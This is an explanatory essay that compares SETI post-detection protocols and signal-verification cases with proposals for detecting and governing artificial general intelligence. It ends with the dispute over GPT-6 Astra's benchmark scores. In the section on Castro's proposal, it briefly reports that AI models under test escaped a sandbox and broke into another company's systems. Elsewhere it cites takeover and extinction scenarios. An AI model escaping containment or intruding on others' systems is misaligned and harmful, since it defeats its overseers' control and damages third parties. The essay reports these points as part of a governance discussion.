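# SETI post-detection protocols and first-contact planning as precedents for governing AI

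## What the SETI protocols are and why they are compared with AI

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technological civilizations beyond Earth. Since 1989, SETI scientists have kept a short set of written principles for what to do if they find such signs, covering how to check the evidence, whom to tell, and whether to answer. Such a plan is called a post-detection protocol. The latest version of the principles is dated 1 June 2026. SETI scientists have maintained them for 37 years without a confirmed detection, and there may never be one.

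People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They want rules in place before anyone builds systems that match or exceed human intelligence, but they disagree about when that will happen and how anyone would know. Several of them have compared the situation to waiting for aliens. If the comparison is sound, the SETI principles are worth reading closely, because they are a long-standing attempt to settle in advance how people should behave on meeting a non-human intelligence.

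### The search and the Academy

SETI astronomers look for technosignatures and do not expect to see extraterrestrial beings themselves. In its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the International Academy of Astronautics defines technosignatures as observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used. Possible technosignatures include narrow-band radio signals, laser light, waste heat from energy use on an enormous scale, and artefacts.

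In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed that astronomers search at radio frequencies near the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen. A year later the American astronomer Frank Drake ran the first search, Project Ozma. He pointed an 85-foot dish in West Virginia at two Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, and heard nothing. Charbonneau (2024) tells the project's history in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*. By 1996 astronomers in five countries had made about sixty more searches, also without finding credible evidence. Astronomers do find candidate signals, which are observations that might be technosignatures. A candidate becomes a confirmed detection only when independent investigators agree that it comes from an extraterrestrial intelligence, and none has been confirmed.

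All of the work described so far involves listening. A much smaller group wants to transmit messages before anyone has confirmed a signal. This is called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) or active SETI, and most of the field's sharper disputes are about it.

The principles come from the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a learned society based in Paris that has no authority over any telescope. Its press release on the new text describes it as an independent, non-governmental organisation, founded in 1960, that brings together experts from space agencies, universities and industry (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). The Academy's SETI Committee dates from 1971.

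### From Byurakan to the 2026 Declaration

American and Soviet scientists held their first joint conference on extraterrestrial intelligence from 5 to 11 September 1971, at the Byurakan Observatory in Soviet Armenia. The participants were more interested in telescopes than in rules. They recommended watching a few hundred nearby stars and designing new instruments, including a radio telescope with a collecting area of more than a square kilometre. Charbonneau describes how travel bans, interference with the mail and attention from the intelligence services made it difficult for the two sides to communicate.

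The IAA's SETI Committee began work on rules of conduct in the mid-1980s, partly out of fear of embarrassment. *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in May 1989, reported that researchers had already had false alarms, often from radar and other man-made interference, and sometimes from blips that never recurred. Any of these could have led someone to claim a discovery before the evidence supported it.

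The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) set out nine principles in its 1989 *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI*, Michaud (1998) condenses them into three rules: confirm the detection with other researchers; inform the public, the scientific community and several international organisations; and send no response until international consultations have taken place. Michaud chaired the IAA subcommittee on communication policy, so this is close to an insider's summary. Five other international bodies in astronomy, space research and space law later endorsed the declaration. In 1992 the IAA asked every organisation running radio searches to sign up, and by Michaud's count all but one of the significant American efforts did. He also complained that the press kept misdescribing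 the declaration, which was entirely voluntary and was neither a treaty nor a product of the United Nations.

The 1989 text, which was addressed to scientists, ruled out a reply before consultations but left the procedure for those consultations to "a separate agreement, declaration or arrangement." The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed a procedure for governments. Under the draft, states would consult within the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) and try to reach a consensus. The UN General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, after the public had had a chance to read it. Until the consultations had taken place, no state should transmit, and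 no state should help anyone who ignored the process.

Only a member government can put an item on COPUOS's agenda, so in September 1996 the Academy sent the draft to all 63 member nations. It was included in a position paper, the International Academy of Astronautics' *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*. The paper predicted that UN bodies, which had more pressing business, would give SETI little attention before a confirmed detection. At first, this prediction was correct. Michaud reported that some governments had expressed interest but none had agreed to propose the item, apparently because each preferred that another go first.

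*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Academy eventually presented the 1989 Declaration and the 1995 draft to COPUOS in 2000, and that the documents received broad recognition from the international scientific community. That recognition had some value, but scientists were mostly persuaded already, and the 1995 draft had been written to win over states.

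In 2010 the SETI Committee adopted a shorter version of the 1989 text. According to Garrett and colleagues, it kept the core aims and was still written mainly for radio searches. It also predated the current mix of social media and AI, which can spread a rumour about a signal much faster than astronomers can make the observations needed to check it. A task group began work in 2022 on its replacement, the Declaration of June 2026. Michael Garrett, the Manchester astrophysicist who chairs the SETI Committee and led the update, said in the press release that it was needed because deepfakes and automated misinformation could turn an unverified claim into confusion or panic.

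### The eight principles

The 2026 Declaration runs to four pages and binds no one. Stripped to a line each, its principles are:

1. **Handling candidate evidence.** The discoverer tries to confirm the find with other investigators, at several facilities and with different instruments.
2. **Communicating and sharing information.** Researchers may report freely on their work, need not disclose their checks before confirmation, and promptly correct a reported candidate that fails.
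3. **Communicating verification.** Once the investigators agree, the discoverers promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General.
4. **Monitoring, archiving and data accessibility.** Scientists keep observing the source and store all the data in at least two places, where others can get at it.
5. **Data and frequency protection.** The discoverers keep tamper-proof records and seek international protection for the radio frequencies concerned.
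6. **Post-detection protocol.** The IAA maintains a sub-committee with expertise in science, law, ethics, social science and communication, to advise after a detection.
7. **Communications following confirmed detection.** Nobody replies while consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies are still under way.
8. **Ethical and legal considerations.** Researchers act honestly, comply with the law, and work with lawyers and ethicists on standards for handling evidence.

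Two footnotes limit the Declaration's scope. The first restricts it to intelligent extraterrestrial life, so a microbe on Mars would fall under other rules. The same footnote excludes unidentified anomalous phenomena (the current official term for UFOs) in the Earth's atmosphere.

The second footnote excludes METI, which is the more consequential omission. In a 1996 position paper, the International Academy of Astronautics held that a message to undetected civilizations raises "essentially the same question" as a reply to a detected one. Michaud wrote that most people in the debate thought the same basic principle of consulting before transmitting should cover both. In the 2026 text, METI is now a "separate and distinct subject" that the Declaration does not address. So an astronomer who has confirmed a signal should wait for international consultation before replying, but the Declaration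 has no guidance for someone who wants to transmit without having detected a signal.

### Where the comparison with AI comes from

None of the eight principles mentions AI. The press release mentions it as a problem for astronomers because it can produce fakes. Before the protocols existed, individual scientists and writers had suggested that AI might resemble what SETI is looking for, or explain why SETI has not found it.

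Iosif Shklovsky, a Soviet astronomer and one of the founders of the field, wrote in the magazine *Soviet Life* in 1965 that any developing civilization faces crises, one of which might be fatal. His example, which Charbonneau quotes, was "a crisis precipitated by the creation of artificial intelligent beings." The following year, he and the American astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people would very likely be able to build such beings some day, and that the beings would be able to improve themselves. At Byurakan in 1971, the scientists spent an afternoon discussing whether AI would revolutionize the world or destroy it, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the participants. SETI researchers had a professional reason to consider anything that might end a civilization early, because Drake's estimate of how many civilizations there are to find depends on how long they last.

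Some of them concluded that the aliens would themselves be machines. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, coined the term "postbiological universe" for a cosmos in which most intelligence is no longer biological. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute has argued that any aliens we meet have probably already developed AI, given how soon humans developed it after radio. Charbonneau is sceptical of the whole tradition. She thinks SETI scientists know nothing about alien societies and have kept projecting the worries of their own decade onto them, first nuclear war and more recently pollution and AI.

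Since about 2014 the borrowing has also gone the other way, with people who write about AI using aliens to make it vivid. In *Intelligent Machines*, Livio (2015) paired Stephen Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced civilization would probably destroy us with his 2014 warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." Livio observed that, if taken seriously, these warnings could imply that we should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines.

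Also in 2014, Hawking wrote an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published in The Independent as *Stephen Hawking*. They imagined a superior alien civilization sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity answering, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They wrote that this was more or less what was happening with AI, since hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. Russell retold the scenario in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the version that Time quotes, the aliens send an e-mail, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

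The joke may well be a fair description of how people have prepared for AI, but it is a little unfair to their preparations for alien contact. By 2019 the IAA had had a plan for thirty years, and that plan ruled out an automatic reply.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wants AI development shut down, also used the image in Time in March 2023. He told readers to picture a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", which starts out confined to computers, rather than as a bookish thinker that lives inside the internet and sends ill-intentioned e-mails. Unlike Russell, who used the image to point out that nobody was preparing, Yudkowsky argued that ordinary preparation would not help because humans would lose.

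The most prominent recent use comes from the head of a frontier developer, that is, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on 26 January 2026, which Kahn (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, put at 20,000 words. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer who has picked up the first alien signal is a candidate to meet the senders, and a panel wants to know what single question she would put to them. She would ask: "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei writes that his mind keeps going back to that scene, and that he wishes we had the aliens' answer. (Michaud had opened his 1998 paper with the same film. He was pleased that the astronomer took the correct first steps, confirming the detection and then telling the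 world.)

In Amodei's opening, the aliens are older survivors who have been through it and could give advice, rather than a stand-in for AI. Later he comes closer to Russell's picture, asking what a national security adviser should make of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He adds that their motives could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien".

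Garrett, who led the 2026 update, has his own theory connecting the two subjects, and it is the only one of these comparisons that comes with a calculation. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, starts from the failure of every search so far. A "great filter" is some barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a lasting, detectable civilization. Garrett proposes that AI is that barrier. Civilizations develop it much faster than they learn to settle other planets, so when it goes wrong, whether through a war fought with AI weapons or through a superintelligence that has no use for its makers, they have nowhere else to survive. He puts this into the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy communicating by radio at a given time:

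N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R\* is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then advanced technology appears. L is the number of years a civilization communicates. Garrett sets the product of the first three terms, which astronomers know fairly well, at about 0.1. He also uses about 0.1 for the product of the next three, a value he calls highly optimistic. This gives N ≈ 0.01 × L. If AI limits L to between 100 and 200 years, N is one or two, and the galaxy should look about as empty as it does.

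The arithmetic is correct, but it is weak support for the theory. Garrett notes that biologists prefer values for the middle terms that are many orders of magnitude smaller. With 0.0001 in place of 0.1, a civilization would have to communicate for 100,000 years before N reached one, and AI would not be needed to explain the silence. The calculation shows only that AI cutting civilizations short is consistent with the observations, as are many other explanations. Garrett still concludes that the world urgently needs to regulate AI, but concedes that doing so will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve."

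These writers make two different comparisons, with different implications for governance. Shklovsky and Garrett, and Amodei in his opening scene, treat AI as a danger that other civilizations may have faced too. That gives us a reason to hurry but no instructions. Russell and Yudkowsky compare AI to the alien itself. Only under their comparison could a plan for contact also serve as a plan for AI, but the comparison itself provides no procedures, which have to come from the IAA's documents.

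There are two competing claims about those documents. The first is that they are useful for AI governance. SETI scientists have worked out who should check an extraordinary claim before anyone announces it, who should be told, and who should wait to act until others have been consulted. Frontier AI developers and governments will face similar decisions, particularly if a company believes it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI.

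The other claim is that the documents are mainly a warning. They are soft law, meaning written rules that are intended to guide conduct but are not legally binding, and they have remained so through every revision since 1989. No extraterrestrial intelligence has ever appeared, so no government had much reason to be the first to accept binding rules. If that is why the rules are weak, rules for AGI may also stay weak until a system exists that can act or answer, and by then it could be late to start strengthening them.

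## How a candidate signal is checked before it is announced

Principle 1 of the 2026 Declaration leaves most of the checking to the discoverer, who "should endeavour to make all efforts to authenticate and substantiate the detection", alone and with other investigators. The International Academy of Astronautics adds that the checks should "ideally" include observations or other examinations at several facilities, by more than one organisation, using different instruments and methods. Because this is only an ideal, a discoverer who cannot get time on a second telescope has not broken the rule.

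The outside checks guard against different mistakes. A fault in one receiver is unlikely to appear in one of another design, and a transmitter near one observatory is usually out of range of another continent's observatories. Researchers at a second organisation are also less likely to be biased by months of hoping that the signal is real.

The rest of the principle warns that first results may be ambiguous and that the analysis may take a long time and yield no definite answer. The Declaration gives no deadline after which a candidate counts as refuted. For a candidate to pass, Principle 3, on announcements, requires the other investigators involved to agree and the discoverers to judge the degree of certainty credible. It sets no numerical threshold and does not require an outside body to sign off. Garrett and colleagues list a clearer procedure for candidate evidence among the changes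 in their September 2025 draft, and the Academy adopted that draft's Principle 1 word for word.

In 1967, British radio astronomers picked up regular pulses from the sky and briefly considered whether they were artificial. Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, recounts that they observed the source repeatedly, checked it with another telescope, and ruled out a hoax and man-made sources, almost as though they were following a protocol written more than twenty years later. The source was a pulsar, a spinning neutron star. Penny also points out that the group was not doing SETI, and concludes that SETI scientists should make sure other astronomers know the protocols exist.

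### Ruling out human interference

Nearly all the artificial-looking signals that radio telescopes pick up come from human technology. In Smithsonian magazine's *Aliens on Line 1*, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute says that a large antenna with a receiver covering ten million frequency channels picks up signals several times a minute. SETI astronomers look for signals only a few hertz wide because no known natural source produces them. But a signal this narrow shows only that there is a transmitter, so astronomers use the remaining tests to determine whose it is.

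Astronomers first test a candidate signal by pointing the telescope away from the target and then back, which is called nodding. A dish is most sensitive in the direction it faces, but it also picks up strong signals from the side. It may receive these 100,000 times more weakly than signals from straight ahead, but a nearby transmitter can still overwhelm a distant one. A nearby transmitter usually shows up wherever the dish points, so a signal that disappears when the dish turns away and returns when it turns back probably comes from that patch of sky.

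Frequency drift is the second test. When a transmitter and a receiver accelerate relative to each other, the received frequency slides up or down at a rate of

drift = f × a / c

where f is the frequency, a the acceleration along the line of sight, and c the speed of light. A transmitter standing on the ground near the telescope has almost no drift. One on another planet should drift, because both planets rotate and orbit. Astronomers can therefore compare the measured drift with what a car, an aircraft, a satellite or a distant planet would produce. Unfortunately, electronic oscillators also drift with temperature and age, so a drifting signal does not necessarily come from a moving transmitter.

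The third test is to look again, preferably with another telescope. Project Phoenix, the SETI Institute's search of the 1990s and early 2000s, was designed to do this. According to the institute's *SETI 101*, the project paired its main dish at Green Bank, West Virginia, with a second telescope in Woodbury, Georgia, and later paired Arecibo in Puerto Rico with Jodrell Bank in England.

### The Wow! signal, 1977

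On 15 August 1977 the Big Ear telescope at Ohio State University recorded a strong narrow-band signal near the hydrogen frequency that Cocconi and Morrison had recommended. Jerry Ehman, a volunteer, found it on a computer printout a few days later and wrote "Wow!" beside it.

The Earth's rotation swept the Big Ear telescope across the sky, so a fixed point stayed in view for 72 seconds. The signal lasted the full 72 seconds, rising and fading as expected from a distant source. But the telescope had two receiving horns that scanned the same spot about three minutes apart, and only one of them detected it.

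The only remaining check was whether the signal repeated, and it has never been detected again. Ehman searched in the following months. Robert Gray tried in 1987 and 1989 from Oak Ridge Observatory, and in 1995 and 1996 with the far more sensitive Very Large Array. In 1999 he and Simon Ellingsen observed from Tasmania in six 14-hour sessions. In May 2022 astronomers searched with two American telescopes for a total of about an hour and a half and found nothing.

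Better analysis of the original data is unlikely to settle the matter, because Big Ear's channels were 10,000 hertz wide, much too wide to show a drift of a few hertz. Astronomers keep proposing explanations. *This mysterious radio signal has puzzled astronomers for nearly 50 years* (Rosa-Aquino, 2026) reports on a series of papers that compare the signal with similar ones from Big Ear and Arecibo and argue that it may not have been aliens. After 49 years there is still no agreed explanation, which Principle 1 allows for.

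### The Project Phoenix false alarm, 1997

In the summer of 1997, the SETI Institute detected a signal that it could test while it was still arriving. Jill Tarter, who led the search, and her team spent hours pointing the 140-foot antenna at Green Bank toward the target and then away from it. The signal disappeared when the antenna moved off the target and returned when it moved back. It was the most promising signal they had found in years of searching.

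The second antenna, in Georgia, had been out of service for a few days. Toward morning the target neared the horizon, and once it set the team would lose it for twelve hours. They considered phoning an observatory in Europe or Australia to continue the observations, but decided they weren't confident enough in the detection. Some of them read the protocols while John Dreher, one of the scientists, compared the signal's frequency with those of known satellites.

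A New York Times reporter who had been tipped off called mid-morning, and Shostak suggested that he call back in three hours. By then Dreher had identified the signal as telemetry from SOHO, a solar observatory operated by NASA and the European Space Agency, which happened to have lined up with the telescope. The episode took less than a day.

Shostak concluded that the protocols "aren't particularly useful in real life", since no scientist needs a document to know that a promising signal should be checked. He has a point, because the team needed a working second antenna more than advice. But the protocols recommend steps like the call to Australia, which the team decided against making. It is a mistake to wait for confidence before asking for an independent observation, because that observation is how a team is supposed to become confident.

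### BLC1, 2019 to 2021

The most thorough check so far was of a signal found in observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Astronomers used the 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia to watch the star for flares for 26 hours over six days in April and May 2019. Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million search funded by the technology investor Yuri Milner, kept the data to search later. Shane Smith, an undergraduate intern, began searching it in June 2020. In late October, among more than four million signals, he found one at 982.002 megahertz that had lasted about five hours on 29 April 2019 and appeared only when the telescope was pointing at the star. The team called it BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

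*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests in order. The team found that the equipment had been working normally. Neither the observatory nor the Australian regulator knew of a transmitter at that frequency, which is in a band reserved for aircraft. The drift was 0.03 hertz per second, which by the formula above corresponds to an acceleration of about one centimetre per second squared. No vehicle or aircraft could have kept up the motion needed to produce that drift for five hours. The team also ruled out the satellites and deep-space probes that were above the horizon, and an asteroid passing within a degree of the star.

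The Breakthrough Listen team then pointed the Parkes telescope back at Proxima Centauri for three to four hours on each of three days in November 2020, again in January 2021, and for twelve hours a day from 29 April to 3 May 2021, repeating the original schedule. They did not detect the signal. If they had stopped there, BLC1 would have remained unexplained, much like the Wow! signal.

The recordings showed that BLC1 was radio interference. The team searched about 7,000 older observations and the rest of the Proxima Centauri data, and found five fainter signals at almost the same frequency on other days. Three of them were still there when the telescope pointed away from its target. The team then searched other frequencies during the five hours when BLC1 was present. The software had already thrown out 111 signals whose frequencies drifted in proportion to BLC1's, because they also appeared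 when the telescope pointed elsewhere. The team inspected these by eye and found that 36 had nearly the same shape as BLC1 and another 27 were mirror images, drifting the other way.

BLC1 and three of its lookalikes were separated by multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, a spacing that a common type of clock in digital electronics would produce. When two signals mix inside electronic equipment, they create new ones at the sums and differences of their frequencies, and BLC1 was one of these. Its strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's nodding, a coincidence that is unlikely for any given signal but less so for the oddest of four million. Nobody has found the equipment responsible. Sheikh told Scientific American, in *A Mysterious ‘Alien Beacon’ Was Actually a False Alarm*, that it may have been a faulty device that its owners later fixed or switched off.

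The results came out in October 2021, about a year after Smith's find. The companion paper, Smith and colleagues (2021), *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, still ranks BLC1 among the most compelling candidates. Sheikh and colleagues turned their work into a ten-step checklist, which is much more specific than Principle 1. Its last step is to observe the target again with the same instrument and with others. They had not done the second part themselves, since all the repeat observations they describe used Parkes. They suggest observing from two sites at once, and note that Parkes and the MeerKAT array in South Africa can both observe Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours at a time.

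By then the public had known about BLC1 for ten months. The Guardian first reported the signal on 18 December 2020, about seven weeks after Smith found it and before most of the analysis was done.

### Scoring a claim on the Rio Scale

SETI scientists have a tool for telling the public how seriously to take such a story. Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the first version in Rio de Janeiro in 2000. It multiplied the importance of a signal by its credibility, but its later online calculator offered only five values for credibility: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Anything short of an outright dismissal therefore got at least 20 per cent, which is wildly generous for a typical SETI signal. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, replaced it with a questionnaire and these formulas:

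R = Q × δ

J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

R is the final score, from 0 to 10. Q is how much the signal would matter if it were real, and δ is the probability that it is. J is the same probability on a scale where 10 means certainty and every two points down divide it by ten, so a J of 8 means 10 per cent and a J of 6 means 1 per cent. Sheikh and colleagues scored BLC1 after finishing their analysis:

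| Term | What the questions are about | Possible range | BLC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Distance, prospects for communication, whether the senders know of us | 0 to 10 | 7 |
| A | Whether the phenomenon is real and others can study it | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| B | Whether the instrument could have produced it | 0 to 10 | 8 |
| C | Whether nature or people could have produced it | 0 to 10 | 1 |

Q is high because Proxima Centauri is 4.2 light-years away, close enough to exchange messages within a decade. J adds up to 6 + 8 + 1 − 20 = −5, but Sheikh and colleagues report it as 0, presumably because the online calculator does not go below that. With J at 0, δ = 10^(−5) and R = 7 × 10^(−5) = 0.00007, which rounds to zero. Using −5 would make δ about 300 times smaller, so the score would still round to zero.

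When news of BLC1 leaked, Pete Worden, who ran the Breakthrough Initiatives, told Scientific American in *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri* that a human cause was 99.9 per cent likely. On that estimate, δ was at most 0.001, J was at most 4, and R was at most 0.007. Forgan and colleagues interpret a J between 1 and 4 to mean that SETI scientists may want to take a look but the press should not bother, yet BLC1 was already a news story in several countries.

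Sheikh and colleagues say that R is not much help with signals like theirs, because the differences that matter fall between 0 and 1. With Q at 7, the score reaches 1 only when the chance that the signal comes from aliens is 14 per cent. They would like a new scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. J is already logarithmic, and Forgan and colleagues advise scientists to publish it along with the other numbers, so reporting J first might be enough.

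The bigger problem is that few people use the scale. Forgan and colleagues wanted every team to score its signals immediately, rescore them as data arrived, and get outsiders to do the same. They admitted that the scale will not be widely used until it is calibrated, which itself requires wide use. The University of St Andrews announced in *How can you tell if that ET story is real?* that the team had submitted the scale to the IAA's SETI committee for ratification, but the 2026 Declaration does not mention it. The scale has some standing among researchers. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) cites it when discussing a proposed scale just for objects that enter the solar system from outside, and calls that proposed scale premature.

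### Outside observers and leaks

The discoverers of the 1997 signal and of BLC1 found their own mistakes. A Russian case better shows what outsiders can add. On 15 May 2015 the RATAN-600 telescope recorded a signal from the direction of HD 164595, a star 94 light-years away. Smithsonian magazine reported that the team saw the signal only once in 39 observations of the star and, after a year of work, decided it was strange. In August 2016 they e-mailed SETI researchers elsewhere.

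Two American teams followed up on the report within days. Andrew Siemion, who led Breakthrough Listen, told NBC Bay Area that his group worked on it at Green Bank from Friday evening into Saturday (*Bay Area Alien Hunters Skeptical of Russian Report of SETI Signal*). He said they relied partly on guesses about what the Russians had done, because there was no paper to consult. Shostak's group pointed the Allen Telescope Array at the star the same Saturday and saw nothing peculiar.

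Neither group needed the Russians' permission or had anything to gain from their being right. Such independence is the main reason SETI verification works as well as it does. Anyone with a suitable telescope can observe the sky, whereas outsiders cannot freely examine an AI model on its developer's servers, and a team that makes a claim knows its rivals can check it within days. However, a second observation cannot disprove a signal that came only once. The procedure has also only had to reject false alarms so far, and the closest it has come to confirming anything strange was the discovery of pulsars.

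Teams have a poor record of keeping candidate signals confidential. The Times learned of the 1997 signal before the team had explained it. The Russian team kept its signal quiet for a year, but it was in the news about a week after they told their colleagues. BLC1 stayed secret for seven weeks. Franck Marchis, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, wrote in the institute's *Did Proxima Centauri Just Call to Say Hello?* that a Breakthrough Listen scientist leaked it, and that there will always be a colleague who leaks such a secret.

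Marchis also asked why the team hadn't immediately alerted other astronomers so they could try to confirm the signal. His two remarks are in tension. The 2026 Declaration does not oblige anyone to disclose checks before a detection is confirmed, but Principle 1 recommends involving other organisations, and each one adds people who might leak the news. A team that follows Principle 1 properly should therefore expect the news to get out before it has a result.

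A leak before the checks are finished may be tolerable. After the BLC1 leak, the analysis continued for months and found that the signal was interference. But early publicity can take up other people's telescope time. When HD 164595 drew attention, the astronomer Eric Korpela complained in a post, quoted by Scientific American in *Have We Detected an Alien Signal?*, that every reputable SETI programme would now have to observe the star because they all depend on public attention for money, and that they would all find nothing.

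## Using the same method to recognise artificial general intelligence

Two published proposals would have AI researchers look for AGI much as astronomers look for technosignatures, with agreed signs, outside checks and a plan for what happens after a detection. Both came out before September 2026, when OpenAI's president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. The argument that followed is a good test of the proposals.

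### An institute to search for AGI

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. The article seems to date from 2023, because it mentions the call for a six-month pause in AI research, made in March of that year, and refers to the "nearly four decades" since the SETI Institute was founded in 1984.

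The SAGI Institute would try to get researchers to agree on the signs of AGI, how to test for it, what levels it comes in, and what to do after finding it. Companies and universities could voluntarily submit their results, and whistleblowers could report researchers who were hiding theirs. Castro thinks the institute might also give the United States and China a shared understanding of whether anyone had built AGI, even while they competed to build it.

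He offers this as an alternative to stricter oversight. He worries that frightened policymakers will hold back useful AI. He argues that a panel modelled on the UN's climate panel would have too little settled science to report, and that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would treat AI like nuclear weapons and probably lead to heavy restrictions. He mainly objects that both would manage the safety of AGI before anyone knows whether AGI is possible. He argues that governments do not let the chance of an alien invasion paralyse their policy on radio or defence, and that they should treat superintelligent AI the same way. Safety research and ordinary product regulation would continue, and the institute would alert the world once AGI arrived and needed "a new level of risk management".

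Under Castro's plan, the stricter measures start only after AGI is detected. That is sensible if the dangerous abilities arrive together with AGI, but some of them came earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in mattered whether or not those models were AGI. A SAGI Institute would have had no particular reason to raise the alarm, because it would have been looking for AGI.

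### Definition, measurement, protocols

The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik made the other proposal in the last of the three essays in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), published in IEEE Spectrum in April 2025. They accept oversight but object that companies study the safety and social effects of AGI only as far as their executives see fit, while universities cannot afford to do much. They want a "SETI for AGI" that would work in three stages.

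The project would start by defining AGI. Researchers disagree about which skills count as intelligence, whether a "general" system must do everything a person can, and whether AGI would have to be conscious. Begoli and Sadovnik want computer scientists, psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and others to agree on a definition.

The next step is to measure intelligence. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by chatting with it, is no longer enough because chatbots now converse so well. Begoli and Sadovnik would use IQ tests as a baseline for one dimension of intelligence and add tests of creative problem-solving, fast learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour. They warn that psychologists designed such tests for people. A machine may get a very high IQ score and still fail at much simpler tasks, or have abilities that no human test covers, so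 researchers would also need to invent new tests.

The last stage is a set of internationally recognised protocols, modelled on SETI's, for openly checking a claim of artificial general intelligence, safely containing the system, and starting to discuss what rights it might have.

Begoli and Sadovnik acknowledge that the analogy "can go only so far". People will build AGI, probably by gradual steps, so detecting it could take years or even decades. Contact with aliens could be sudden, and nobody controls whether they exist.

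I doubt that SETI supports putting the definition first.

SETI astronomers have never agreed on what intelligence is. They avoid the question by searching for something they can observe, narrow-band radio signals. AI researchers who followed their example would look for specific, measurable abilities that matter in their own right, and leave the definition of "general intelligence" to philosophers.

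### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended his briefing to reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He gave this as his own belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes, however, that the company's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

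Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves a player needs relative to a human baseline, which ARC Prize set using about 500 members of the public before releasing the test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

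ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use, what it remembers from one step to the next, and what happens when the record of its work gets too long.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the record gets long it condenses the older material, which engineers call compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through before it acts:

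| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work apparently helped far more than extra reasoning did.

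OpenAI was already making this point before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the company's engineers investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, Sol had to work out the game afresh after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves from it. When the engineers kept Sol's reasoning between moves and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

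The complaint is reasonable because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, which arguably makes the adapter the fairer way to compare Astra with people. For comparing models from different companies, the Standard harness is fairer. ARC Prize also defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games even under those conditions. It now plans to publish both results, clearly labelled.

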